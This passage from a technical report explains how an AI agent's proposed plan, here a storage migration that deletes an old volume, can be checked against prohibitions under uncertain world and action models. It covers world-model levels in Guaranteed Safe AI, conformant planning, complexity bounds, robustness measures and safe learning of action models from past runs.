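A model can be sound without being precise. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the position paper, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be enough for a safety rule. The post also describes a useful model that lacks this kind of guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat. Adding three springs to the simulation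 approximated this contact well enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had certified a limit on the error.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on the same principle as specifications, this time from Level 0 to Level 5.

| Level | World model | Possible version for the migration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI system's training data and design | The agent relies on whatever it learned about storage tools |
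| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts the result of each command |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models, which people can test against models of their own | Engineers check that it gives enough weight to a model in which A is true |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | Storage engineers approve every stated effect, including A and B |
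| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A model of the disks and network with a proof that starts from physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule that the plan contains no delete command |

The rule at Level 5 is easy to check because it concerns only the text of the plan. "The records survive" could never pass at that level, because in some possible worlds the disks fail while the agent does nothing.

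Language models can write world models as programs, which Dalrymple and colleagues would place at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly someone audits them. Audits still matter with recent systems. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes a 2025 case study by Ramani and colleagues in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it remained unresolved whether the models had the right meaning.

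Level 4 is far from practical for a company's servers. Building and verifying such a model would take an immense amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to reduce this by stacking approximations, much as physicists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The specification must also keep the system within conditions where the physical theories are known to hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still hard to construct.

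One system can mix levels, with rigorous models for its equipment and weaker ones for people, such as the sets of possible behaviours mentioned earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an artificial general intelligence. Sets are easier to write, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of three employees might do nothing, lock a record or add a new one while the copy runs, the verifier has to cover 3^3 = 27 combinations. Writing a set doesn't require predicting what the employees will do, but it does require deciding which behaviours to leave out, because no plan will pass if the set includes an employee who erases every copy.

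### How wide the set should be

The same decision arises for tools. A wider set of models is more likely to contain the true one, but fewer plans pass the check because each must be safe under more models. Three plans to compare are the original migration, a version that deletes the volume only if a record-by-record comparison finds the copy complete, and a version that stops after step 2.

| What the set of models allows | Original plan | Plan with comparison | Stop after step 2 |
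|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B (1 model) | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Any combination of A and B (4 models) | not cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Also, the comparison may wrongly report a match (8 models) | not cleared | not cleared | cleared |
| Also, copying may damage the old volume and its snapshot (16 models) | not cleared | not cleared | not cleared |

Each added doubt can only remove plans from the cleared list. In the third row, only one of the eight models blocks the plan with the comparison. In that model, both flaws exist and the comparison also fails. An engineer who thinks this is too cautious can test the comparison tool or explicitly accept the risk. Dropping the model without evidence would also clear the plan, but it would hide the assumption.

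Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that any usable set will contain the truth. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the method only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather work out the threats directly. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* similarly argues that proofs about simplified models will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model needs to be sound, not exact, and that other approaches to safety also rest on assumptions about the world, which are usually less explicit.

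The reply is logically correct, but the table shows its drawback. A modeller can answer each doubt about accuracy by widening the set, until no useful plan passes the check. Guaranteed Safe AI is therefore most promising where a fairly narrow set is defensible, as with a documented storage tool, and least promising in the cases its critics emphasize most.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough world models must be possible, because an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans shows that the world is predictable enough. But such a system would show only that somebody or something can predict the relevant events. Its knowledge might be stored in a neural network in a form that no verifier can use.

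They suggest including the chance that the model is wrong in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, that is about 97 per cent for the three steps of the migration and 37 per cent for a plan of a hundred steps. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies.

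### Finding errors in the model

Observing what the tools do can show that a set of models is too narrow. If an engineer deletes an empty test volume and its snapshot disappears, the two models in which A is false are wrong, and two remain. If the snapshot stays but nobody can open it, none of the four models allows that result, so the set is missing a possibility. A set that is too wide never contradicts an observed result, because it allows whatever happens. The problem shows only when the check rejects plans that people have good reason to trust.

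Such a refusal needs careful interpretation. Suppose the company has run its migration script safely fifty times. If the model implies that step 2 can't run, the model is wrong, because it already has. If the model implies only that the script *could* lose records, it may be too cautious, or the script may have been safe only because no record was locked during those runs. In the latter case, it would be a mistake to remove the possibility of lost records from the model.

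Several systems use past runs to correct a model. Weber (2011) built an agent called Goalie, which watches the state of its environment and works out which gaps in its action descriptions could explain a failure. This kind of trial and error is suitable for an empty test volume, but not for the company's only records. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017) describes a planner that uses successful past plans to make new plans more robust and to save modelling work. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) deals with models that are missing whole features. Its algorithm searches for candidate models that fit examples from human users, assuming that the right model is minimal. That assumption is risky for safety, because a minimal model may leave out the key to an encrypted snapshot if no example needed it.

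Checking can continue while the plan runs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative policy when they disagree. In the migration, the monitor would have to detect the incomplete copy before step 3, because by the time it detected the missing snapshot, the records would be gone.

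A modeller can also test the model before anyone proposes a plan, by searching it for unsafe plans. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) does this partly with a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible runs for a counterexample, a run that breaks a rule. Earlier methods did not constrain the search by the planner's goal, so they returned runs that no sound planner would propose.

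Their main example is a model of cave diving, with the rule that a diver must never be under water away from the entrance without a full oxygen tank at hand. With no goal, the search returned a diver who takes one tank, swims in and is stranded. When the goal was only to photograph a location, the diver took the picture and was then stranded. When the goal also required a return to the surface, the diver came back, went in again and ran out of oxygen. Shrinah and Eder therefore ended each run as soon as it reached the goal. With p for the safety rule, g for the goal and ◇ for "at some point", the property to verify was

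¬(◇¬p ∧ ◇g),

which means that no run both breaks the rule and reaches the goal. Neither of the two tools they used then found a counterexample.

Irrelevant counterexamples matter because designers may restrict the model to get rid of them. In the migration, an open-ended search would return the single action "delete the old volume", which loses the records and achieves nothing. A designer might then add the precondition that a snapshot exists, even though the real tool will delete the volume without one. If the model treats an action with a false precondition as having no effect, it now predicts that deletion without a snapshot leaves the volume untouched, and a checker that relies on it can approve a plan that loses all the records.

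Shrinah and Eder's test covers one starting state and one goal at a time, and assumes a planner that never adds unnecessary steps. A language-model agent may add such steps or abandon a plan halfway, so a counterexample that never reaches the goal can still be a useful warning. The test also takes the action descriptions as given. If the migration model omits both A and B, every plan that reaches the goal keeps an intact copy throughout, so the migration model passes the test.

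## Checking a plan against every model still possible

Once the modeller has fixed the set of candidate models and someone has written the prohibition as a formula, the check is a calculation. It follows conformant planning, except that the plan must avoid the forbidden states under every candidate model rather than reach a goal from every possible starting state.

### Projecting the plan and searching for a counterexample

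The direct method is to take each candidate model in turn, work out the state after each step, and check it against the prohibition. The migration has four models and three steps, so this takes twelve updates. The records are lost only in the model where A and B are both true, and only after step 3. A candidate model together with a step at which the plan breaks the prohibition is called a *counterexample*.

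The checker can avoid listing the models by keeping A and B as symbols. V, S and C again stand for the old volume, the snapshot and a complete copy on the new server.

| After | V | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | true | false | false |
| step 1 | true | true | false |
| step 2 | true | true | not B |
| step 3 | false | not A | not B |

In the last row, V, S and C are all false exactly when A and B are both true, so four rows cover all four models. A logic solver can work from the same equations. The checker adds the claim that V, S and C are all false after some step, and the solver looks for values of A and B that satisfy both the equations and this claim. Here it returns "A true, B true, step 3". For the plan that stops after step 2, it finds nothing, because V is true in every remaining row. That argument proves that no counterexample exists. The certificate consists of this proof,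 the assumed starting state and the list of candidate models.

*Towards Automated Integration of Guess and Check Programs in Answer Set Programming* applies this arrangement to a standard planning puzzle, in which an agent has to disarm a bomb by dunking it in a toilet and flushing. One logic program guesses a two-step plan. A second program searches the plan's possible executions, with a constraint that discards any that disarm the bomb, so it has no solution exactly when the plan works in every case. The only plan that meets this condition is to dunk the bomb and then flush.

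Conformant planning tools are often built to handle uncertainty about the starting state, whereas A and B are uncertainties about actions. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* converts uncertainty about actions into uncertainty about the starting state by adding hidden facts, which are true or false from the start and which no action changes. With A and B as hidden facts, the migration has four possible starting states, and deletion gets a conditional effect that makes S false if A is true. An action with k uncertain preconditions and effects in total needs 2^k conditional effects after the conversion, so a "pick up" action with one of each needs four.

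A checker can also track the whole set of possible states as the plan proceeds. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) mentions an early example, Michie's Blind Robot problem of 1974, in which a robot without sensors may start anywhere in a room and needs a plan guaranteed to reach a goal. Suppose the room is a ten-by-ten grid and the walls stop the robot. Nine moves west reduce the hundred possible positions to ten, and nine moves north then reduce those to one. The formula "the robot is in the westernmost column" describes all ten positions left after the moves west, so the program does not have to store them separately. The paper's planner, CMBP, uses such formulas, and its performance did not depend directly on the number of initial states or uncertain effects.

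If the plan branches, the checker follows the branch each candidate model would lead to. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* (Tu, Son and Baral, 2006) describes a security robot that must leave a window locked. The robot knows the window is shut, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock would lock an unlocked window but unlock a locked one, so no fixed sequence of actions works. The robot can look first and flip the lock only if the window is shut but unlocked. One of the paper's plans does nothing if the robot finds the window open, which would leave it unsecured. The plan still passes, because no possible starting state leads to that branch.

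Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, use formulas like those in the migration table to explain failures. Their planner, DeFault, labels each fact and action with the candidate models in which it fails. In their example, the plan consists of actions a, b and c, and it fails if

- a turns out to need the fact r,
- a turns out to remove the fact p, or
- b turns out to remove the fact q *and* c turns out to need it.

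Each line is a diagnosis, a minimal combination of unknowns that is enough to cause the failure. The migration has one diagnosis, which contains both A and B. Weber and Bryce describe Garland and Lesh's risk measures as essentially single-fault diagnoses, which would miss this one. The diagnosis also helps whoever has to act on the result, because ruling out either A or B, perhaps with data from earlier runs, would clear the plan.

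### Winslett's two methods

Winslett describes two ways to test the robot Robbie's plan. The first is a proof over every possible world, which corresponds to the check above. The second adds the constraint to every action's preconditions, which lets Robbie test each action separately.

Copying "V or S or C" into the preconditions would not protect the records. Just before step 3 the old volume still exists, so the formula is true and the deletion goes ahead. The formula becomes false only afterwards, when no further action is left to test it. The precondition has to describe what must be true *beforehand* for the constraint to hold *afterwards*. Deletion makes V false, leaves C alone and preserves S only if A is false, so its new precondition is

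C or (S and not A).

When the plan reaches step 3, S is true, and C is true unless B holds. The precondition then reduces to "not A, or not B". Robbie does not know whether this is true, so is not allowed to delete the volume.

Winslett found the two methods very similar in computational complexity. The migration suggests that this is because checking the new precondition and constructing the proof both require Robbie to work out what holds before step 3 in every candidate model. But the precondition belongs to the action, so a company could work it out once and apply it to every later plan that deletes the volume. The company would have to work it out again if the prohibition changed, and would have to redo a proof about one plan if either the plan or the prohibition changed.

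### How hard the check is

Thirty yes-or-no unknowns give more than a billion candidate models. Solvers can usually avoid checking them one by one, but no known method is fast in every case. This is because checking a plan can be as hard as satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for some variables that meet a list of conditions. Any satisfiability problem can be turned into a plan to check. Each variable becomes an unknown fact about the tools, each step of the plan marks one condition as met if the facts satisfy it, and the prohibited outcome is that every condition is marked. The plan is then safe exactly when no set of values meets all the conditions.

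Satisfiability is the standard *NP-complete* problem, meaning that a solution is easy to confirm but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find. A counterexample to a plan can be similarly hard to find, but if the plan is of moderate length and chance plays no part, anyone can confirm one by running the plan through a single model. Showing that no counterexample exists is *coNP-complete*, the equivalent of NP-complete for problems that ask whether no solution exists. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) notes that verifying a conformant plan remains hard even when its length is restricted.

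Memory is less of a problem than time. Haslum and Jonsson's *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (1999) observes that a program can explore every execution of a given plan depth-first. The program follows one run to the end, returns to the latest point with an untried result, and continues from there. A plan of 40 steps with two possible results each has about a trillion runs, but the program needs to store only the 40 results of the current run.

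Finding a plan is harder than checking one, which helps a checker that only has to judge an agent's proposal. *Computational complexity of planning and approximate planning in the presence of incompleteness* reports that finding a plan of limited length is NP-complete with full information about the starting situation. With incomplete information, it is complete for the next level of difficulty, Σ₂ᵖ. Problems at that level have the form "is there a plan that works for every possibility?" When the agent supplies the plan, the checker only has to determine whether that plan works for every possibility.

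This pattern also appears in the verification of hyperproperties, which are properties, such as rules about information flow, that relate several runs of a system to one another. In *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking of ∃*∀* Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) show that checking hyperproperties of the form "there are runs such that, for all other runs, …" is closely related to computing a conformant plan.

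The Σ₂ᵖ result can depend on a guarantee that the agent can carry out every action. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* reports a setting in which the problem rises to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, even for plans with a single action. Haslum and Jonsson proved that finding a conformant plan with no limit on its length is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. With n facts, the best general limit they give on the length of the shortest plan is 2^(2^n) steps, the number of different sets of states. That is 256 for the migration's three facts, and more than four billion if A and B are added as hidden facts.

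A checker can save time by giving up completeness. Tu and colleagues replace the set of possible states with a list of the facts true in all of them. They proved that conclusions from this list are sound, and using it reduces the planning problem from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to NP-complete. In the migration, the list after step 3 contains only "V is false". S and C are unknown, so the checker cannot rule out that both are false, and it correctly withholds approval.

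The list loses information about how unknown facts are connected. Suppose the vendor guarantees that no platform has both flaws. An exact check then considers three models and passes the plan. The list after step 3 is the same as it was without the guarantee, so the approximate check still rejects the plan. According to Haslum and Jonsson, such a summary loses nothing only when each fact is either known or independent of all the others. Tu and colleagues report that incompleteness was not really an issue on the benchmarks in the literature, but those are planning puzzles. In safety work, engineers often add safeguards because they expect them not to fail together.

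### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

The optimistic convention in planning with incomplete models ignores possible deletions and assumes possible gains. As Weber and Bryce explain, a plan that cannot reach its goal under the most favourable model cannot reach it under any, so the planner can discard it. DeFault then counts the models in which the remaining plans fail.

Without that count, the convention establishes very little. Weber and Bryce's three-action plan, the earlier example with five doubtful entries and 32 candidate models, is valid under the convention. It succeeds only if both single faults are absent and at most one member of the remaining pair is present. This allows three combinations of the pair, and the fifth entry can take either of its two values without affecting the result, so the plan works in 6 models and fails in 26.

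For a prohibition, a useful shortcut is to check the plan against only the least favourable model, because a plan that is harmless under that model is harmless under all of them. Checking the migration under the optimistic reading would accept it, while checking it under the pessimistic reading, where A and B are both true, finds the loss immediately. The pessimistic check is sound for this ban because removing either flaw can only leave more copies.

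But there may be no single model that is the worst case for every rule. Suppose a privacy rule also forbids leaving any copy of the records on the old platform. If A is false, the snapshot stays behind and breaks the privacy rule. If A and B are both true, the records are lost. A checker that considered only one value of A would miss either the privacy violation or the loss. Making a new fact true can also be dangerous. If an action might make the records public, the cautious assumption is that it does.

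A safety model also has to state what an action does when it fails. The 2013 version of *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* uses the term "generous execution semantics" for the rule that a failed action changes nothing. This rule suits a planner that adds backup actions in case some actions fail, but it is a poor guide to harm. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* mentions a gas cooker on which turning on a burner may or may not require pressing a spark button. If the button is required, turning the knob without pressing it has no effect under the generous rule, but in a real kitchen it could fill the room with unlit gas.

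### How much probability the harmful models carry

For a prohibition with a probability limit, the checker needs to know how likely the harmful models are, as well as whether any exist. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* supplies a measure for goals. The *robustness* of a plan π is the total probability of the candidate models under which it succeeds:

R(π) = sum of Pr(M) over all M under which π reaches the goal.

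The paper's eight-model example has three facts, p₁, p₂ and p₃. Only p₂ is true at the start, and the goal is to make p₃ true. Action a₁ makes p₂ and p₃ true but may need p₁ to be true first. Action a₂ needs p₂ to be true, may make p₃ true and may make p₁ false. The plan is a₁ followed by a₂. Whether a₂ makes p₁ false doesn't affect the goal, so each row below represents two of the eight candidate models.

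| Does a₁ need p₁? | Does a₂ add p₃? | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a₁ does nothing, a₂ reaches the goal | success |
| yes | no | neither action reaches the goal | failure |
| no | yes | a₁ reaches the goal | success |
| no | no | a₁ reaches the goal | success |

If w is the probability that a₁ needs p₁ and v is the probability that a₂ adds p₃, then R = 1 − w(1 − v), because the plan fails only when a₁ does nothing and a₂ does not add p₃. This gives the earlier figures of 3/4 when both weights are ½ and 0.55 when w rises to 0.9. Both figures depend on the generous rule. If a failed action ends the plan, as in standard planning models, the plan also fails in the first row. Its robustness is then 1 − w, which lowers the two figures to 0.5 and 0.1.

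The corresponding quantity for a prohibition is the sum of Pr(M) × p(M) over all candidate models, where p(M) is the probability that the plan leads to the prohibited outcome if M is true. If no model involves chance, every p(M) is 0 or 1, and the sum is the total probability of the models in which the plan leads to that outcome. High robustness does not imply low risk. If the migration's only goal were to remove the old volume, the plan would achieve it under all four models and have a robustness of 1, even though it destroys the records under one of them.

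Weighing the possible models can be harder than finding one in which the plan causes harm. The 2013 version of *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* states that computing robustness is *#P-complete*, even when all candidates are equally likely. #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. The proof starts from formulas in which every condition has the form "x or y". Making every variable true satisfies such a formula, but no fast method is known for counting all the ways to satisfy it. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* shows that computing robustness is equivalent to weighted model counting, which adds up the weights of a formula's solutions.

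A checker often does not need the exact total weight of the harmful models. It can refuse a plan once the weight of the harmful models it has found exceeds the permitted limit δ, and pass the plan once the weight of the harmless ones reaches 1 − δ. Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*, introduced lower and upper bounds that approximate robustness, and used them to guide a planner's search. Similar bounds on risk could settle many checks without a full count.

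The measure also shows whether an extra safeguard makes a plan more likely to succeed. In one experiment in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, robots load heavy containers onto trucks. Each manufacturer's robots have a 0.7 probability of sharing a fault, independently of other manufacturers' robots. With robots from k manufacturers, the probability of success is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.30 for one manufacturer, 0.51 for two and 0.83 for five. By contrast, a second snapshot of the old volume would not make the migration safer, because under A the deletion would delete both snapshots.

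All these sums require a finite set of weighted models. *Domain Concretization from Examples* points out that if a model may be missing whole features, the number of candidates is infinite, because one can always add dummy facts. In its example, a robot that delivers 3D-printed objects has a model that leaves out temperature, so it might hand a worker an object that is still hot. The paper's algorithm keeps a set of minimal models and chooses a plan that succeeds under as many of them as possible. This is reasonable for pursuing a goal, but a flat ban requires that the plan cause no harm under any candidate model.

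### The migration's risk with and without independence

Suppose there is evidence that A has a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.05. If they are independent, the risk of losing the records is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If nothing is known about how they are related, let x be the probability that both are true. The probabilities of the other three combinations of A and B then follow from x.

| Candidate model | If A and B are independent | In general |
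|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.01 | x |
| A only | 0.19 | 0.20 − x |
| B only | 0.04 | 0.05 − x |
| Neither | 0.76 | 0.75 + x |

No probability can be negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 0.05. The general rule is

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

How much this matters depends on the limit set for risk. If the limit is 0.02, the plan passes if A and B are independent, but it is undecided if their relation is unknown. If the limit is 0.001, the plan fails if A and B are independent, and it is again undecided if their relation is unknown, since x might be zero. If the limit is 0.05, the plan passes in both cases.

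An engineer may know something about how A and B are related without knowing that they are independent. The risk equals 0.2 × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is the probability of B on platforms where A is true. This probability would be 0.05 if A and B were independent, and 0.25 at the upper limit of x. If a survey of platforms that remove snapshots along with the volume supports a figure of at most 0.1, the risk is at most 0.02 and the plan meets that ceiling.

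*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* assumes that the unknowns are independent, partly because the modeller would need to know much more to describe how they are connected. Bounds on the risk can be calculated without that description. Ten unknowns give 1,024 candidate models, whose weights must add up to one and agree with the ten known probabilities. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest and largest values of a sum under such conditions, then gives the range of the risk. The range may be wide, but it does not depend on the unchecked assumption of independence.

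The assumption of independence matters most when a plan relies on one safeguard to cover for another. Under the original rule, where both safeguards have to fail, the true risk could be five times the figure calculated by assuming independence. If the company required *two* intact copies at the end instead of one, either flaw alone would break the rule. The risk would then be 0.25 − x, which is 0.24 under independence and between 0.20 and 0.25 in general.

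## Learning action models that permit only what past runs support

The checks described so far depend on someone writing down what each action might need or change. A checker with records of past runs can instead learn an action model from them and refuse any step whose result it cannot infer from those records. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, developed such a method for cases where a failed attempt is unacceptable. Their example is a team of tiny robots that would deliver drugs inside a patient's body and could not stop to replan. The learner is not allowed to experiment, so it uses only runs that others have completed, such as migrations that human operators carried out.

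### Starting with every precondition and no effects

A *literal* is a fact or its negation, so V ("the old volume exists") and ¬V are both literals. The learner starts with every literal as a precondition of every action, and with no effects. No state makes both V and ¬V true, so this first model permits nothing. The learner then takes each recorded transition, which consists of the state before an action, the action and the state after it, and applies three rules:

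1. A literal that was false before the action is not a precondition.
2. A literal that is false after the action is not an effect.
3. A literal that was false before the action and is true after it is an effect.

If s is the state before each recorded use of action a, and s′ the state after it, the rules put these limits on the true preconditions and effects:

pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

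The first line means that every actual precondition held before every recorded use. The second means that the actual effects include every literal that ever became true, and that all the actual effects held after every use. The learner chooses the longest list of preconditions and the shortest list of effects within these limits. Rule 2 has nothing to remove because the list of effects starts empty.

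Suppose Unknown A is true, so deleting a volume also removes its snapshots, but nobody has noticed. The records contain two deletions, and the new server held a complete copy before each. There was no snapshot before the first deletion. There was one before the second, and it was gone afterward. S still means that the snapshot exists, and C that the new server holds a complete copy.

| Deletions seen so far | Preconditions in the model | Effects in the model |
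|---|---|---|
| None | V, ¬V, S, ¬S, C, ¬C | none |
| The first | V, ¬S, C | ¬V |
| Both | V, C | ¬V, ¬S |

After the first run, the learned model doesn't include deletion's effect on snapshots, because no snapshot existed during that run. This omission is harmless because the model allows deletion only when no snapshot exists. After the second run, the learner removes that precondition and adds the loss of the snapshot as an effect.

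C remains a precondition because the new server held a complete copy during both deletions. The real tool doesn't require one, but the extra precondition protects the records. Under Unknown B the copy may be incomplete, so the checker can't show that the model permits step 3, and it refuses the migration. If a record-by-record comparison first finds the copy complete, the model permits the deletion. Suppose a third run then deletes a volume that has a snapshot but no complete copy. C is no longer a precondition, and the model predicts that if the copy is incomplete, step 3 will leave V, S and C all false. The checker still refuses the original plan, but now because of this predicted loss.

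### Why a check in the learned model holds in reality

Let M be the real action model and M′ the learned one, and let a_M(s) be the state that action a leads to from state s according to M. M′ is *safe* with respect to M if, for every state s and action a,

pre_M′(a) ⊆ s → (pre_M(a) ⊆ s and a_M′(s) = a_M(s)).

Whenever the learned model permits an action, the action is possible and leads to exactly the predicted state. "Safe" here refers only to the accuracy of the predictions, so a safe model can permit an action that destroys every record, as long as it predicts the destruction.

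If M′ permits every action in a plan and the plan never enters the set F of forbidden states in M′, then the real run never enters F either. The real system starts in the same state as the model. Since M′ permits the first action, that action works in reality and leads to the predicted state. The same argument applies to each later action, so the real run passes through exactly the states that the checker examined. Any order rule that the plan obeys in M′ also holds in the real run, because order rules depend only on the sequence of actions and states. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, give this transfer from planning to execution as part of their reason for calling such models safe.

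The argument holds only if the checker refuses any plan with a step that the model does not permit. Under the generous rule from the previous section, where a failed action changes nothing, a checker with the model from the first run would assume that deleting a volume that has a snapshot leaves both in place. It would approve the migration, but the deletion would actually remove both.

A safe model leaves out much of what the real system can do, so a check that finds no prohibited outcome would normally be weak evidence. The omissions are harmless here because the model leaves out only actions that the agent could choose to take. It includes every possible result of the actions it permits.

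### How much the model permits, and after how many runs

Stern and Juba proved that the learned model is safe however few runs it comes from. The difficult case is an effect the learner has missed. If deletion makes ¬S true but no recorded run shows that change, then ¬S already held before every recorded deletion, so it is still a precondition. The model therefore permits deletion only when ¬S already holds, and the missed effect changes nothing.

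*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) showed that no safe model consistent with the same runs permits more than the learned model does. Any precondition that the runs have not ruled out could be real, so a model without it might permit an action that fails. The paper also extended the method to actions with parameters, such as "delete volume x", so that a run with one volume provides evidence about all the others. This assumes that the platform treats volumes alike, apart from differences that the model represents.

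Safety does not depend on the number of runs, but usefulness does. Let N be the number of distinct facts that could appear in an action's description, added up over all actions. Each fact can appear as true, as false or not at all, both in the preconditions and in the effects, which gives 3^(2N) possible models. Consider a model that would block a step in more than a fraction ε of new runs. It survives m independent runs with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Multiplying this by the number of models and requiring the result to be at most δ gives

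m ≥ (1/ε)(2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ)).

With that many runs, the learned model can, with probability at least 1 − δ, solve all but a fraction ε of new solvable problems from the same source. In Juba and colleagues' small delivery example, with a truck and a package, N is 6, and ε = δ = 0.05 requires 324 runs. The number of runs required does not depend on the number of trucks, packages or places. In the original method, which treated every combination of action and objects as a separate action, it grew slightly faster than the number of those combinations.

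ε limits how often a checker refuses a familiar kind of plan merely for lack of evidence. This limit is guaranteed only if old and new plans come from the same source, so an agent that plans differently from the operators who produced the runs may have many more plans refused. The safety guarantee does not depend on this condition.

### The test on twelve competition domains

Juba and colleagues tested the method on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, parking cars and painting floor tiles. They had a planner with the true action model solve generated problems, then gave the learner the resulting transitions one at a time until its model matched the true one. One run was enough in eleven domains, and Parking needed two.

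The researchers compared safe learning with FAMA, an algorithm that looks for any action model consistent with the runs. FAMA also found the true model every time, but it always needed at least as many transitions, and often more. On the largest floor-painting problem it needed 52 transitions, while safe learning needed 16. Consistency is also a weaker property than safety. A model with the right effects and no preconditions is consistent with every successful run, but it permits actions that can't be carried out in the real system.

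Learning took far fewer runs than the 324 in the delivery example, partly because the bound covers the worst case and partly because a single competition run may use the same action on many objects in different situations. A company's migration script deletes one volume in much the same circumstances each time, so its hundredth run may provide no new evidence. The researchers could also tell when learning was finished because they had the true model, which a company would not have.

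They used only domains in which each parameter of an action refers to a different object. If someone gives the same volume twice to a command that takes two volumes, and that volume ends up locked, the learner can't tell whether the command locks the first volume it is given, the second or both. An extended version of the method handles such cases safely, but building its model can take exponential time.

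### A pessimistic model and an optimistic one

The safe model discards information about the other models that fit the data. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) keeps all of them in a *version space*, the set of hypotheses consistent with every example so far (the remaining candidate models, in this report's terms). The paper's algorithm, VSLAM, stores only the boundaries of the set, because every hypothesis between them also fits the examples.

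The pessimistic boundary gives a *sound* model, which is another name for the safe model above. It contains a transition only if every candidate model does. The optimistic boundary leads to a *complete* model, which contains a transition if any candidate does:

T_sound = ⋂ T_M and T_complete = ⋃ T_M,

where T_M is the set of transitions that candidate M allows. Aineto and Scala proved that the sound model is the most permissive one with its guarantee and the complete model the least permissive with its own. To cover all the candidates, the complete model allows an action to have several alternative preconditions and several possible results.

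A checker can clear a plan earlier with the complete model than with the sound one. After the first deletion, the sound model forbids any deletion while a snapshot exists, even if a comparison has found a complete copy on the new server. The complete model allows the deletion and gives two possible results, one with the snapshot and one without. The copy remains in both, because the first run showed that deletion doesn't remove it. Because the complete model is an over-approximation and neither result is in F, the checker can rule out the loss after a single run. However, the complete model may allow an action that the real tool would reject, so the checker needs separate information about the state a rejected action leaves.

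VSLAM also learns from failed attempts. Suppose that, after both deletions, an operator tries to delete a volume that no longer exists, while the complete copy is still in place, and gets an error. The only possible preconditions left were V and C, and C was true, so V must be a real precondition. It is still unknown whether deletion requires a complete copy and whether it produces one. The data do not rule out the second possibility, however implausible, because C was true after both recorded deletions. Trying to delete a test volume that has no complete copy would answer both questions.

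When the boundaries meet, one candidate remains, and it is the true model if the assumptions hold. If no candidate remains, the data contain an error or the true model was never among the candidates. This *collapse* gives a warning that the simpler safe-learning algorithm does not provide.

Aineto and Scala tested both models on four competition domains, using half of the transitions for learning and half for testing. They added parameters to the actions to make learning harder. The complete model generally scored better at first, and the sound model overtook it after more examples. Their score balances wrongly accepted transitions against wrongly rejected ones, so it is a poor guide for a safety check, where wrongly accepting a transition is usually far more harmful.

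### Effects that depend on circumstances

Unknown B is a *conditional effect*, because the copying tool produces a complete copy only if no record is locked. The basic method can go wrong here because it assumes that an action has the same effects every time it runs. Let L mean that some record is locked. In the first recorded copy, no record is locked and C becomes true, so the learner makes C an effect and keeps ¬L as a precondition. The model then correctly forbids copying while records are locked. In the second recorded copy, some records are locked, and the tool finishes without completing the copy. Rule 1 removes ¬L from the preconditions, but the algorithm never removes an effect, so the model now predicts a complete copy even when records are locked. A checker using this model would pass the migration, and if A is also true, the records would be lost. VSLAM would detect the problem,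 because C cannot be an unconditional effect and still be false after the second copy.

Conditional-SAM, an algorithm by Mordoch and colleagues, lists the conditions that could trigger each change. Suppose each condition has at most one literal. After the first run, the possible triggers for C are V, S, ¬C, ¬L or no condition, since each held when the copy became complete. The second run eliminates every condition that held while C stayed false, which leaves only ¬L. The model now contains the correct effect, that copying makes C true if no record is locked. If several possible triggers had remained, the model would permit copying only when all of them held, when none did, or when C was already true.

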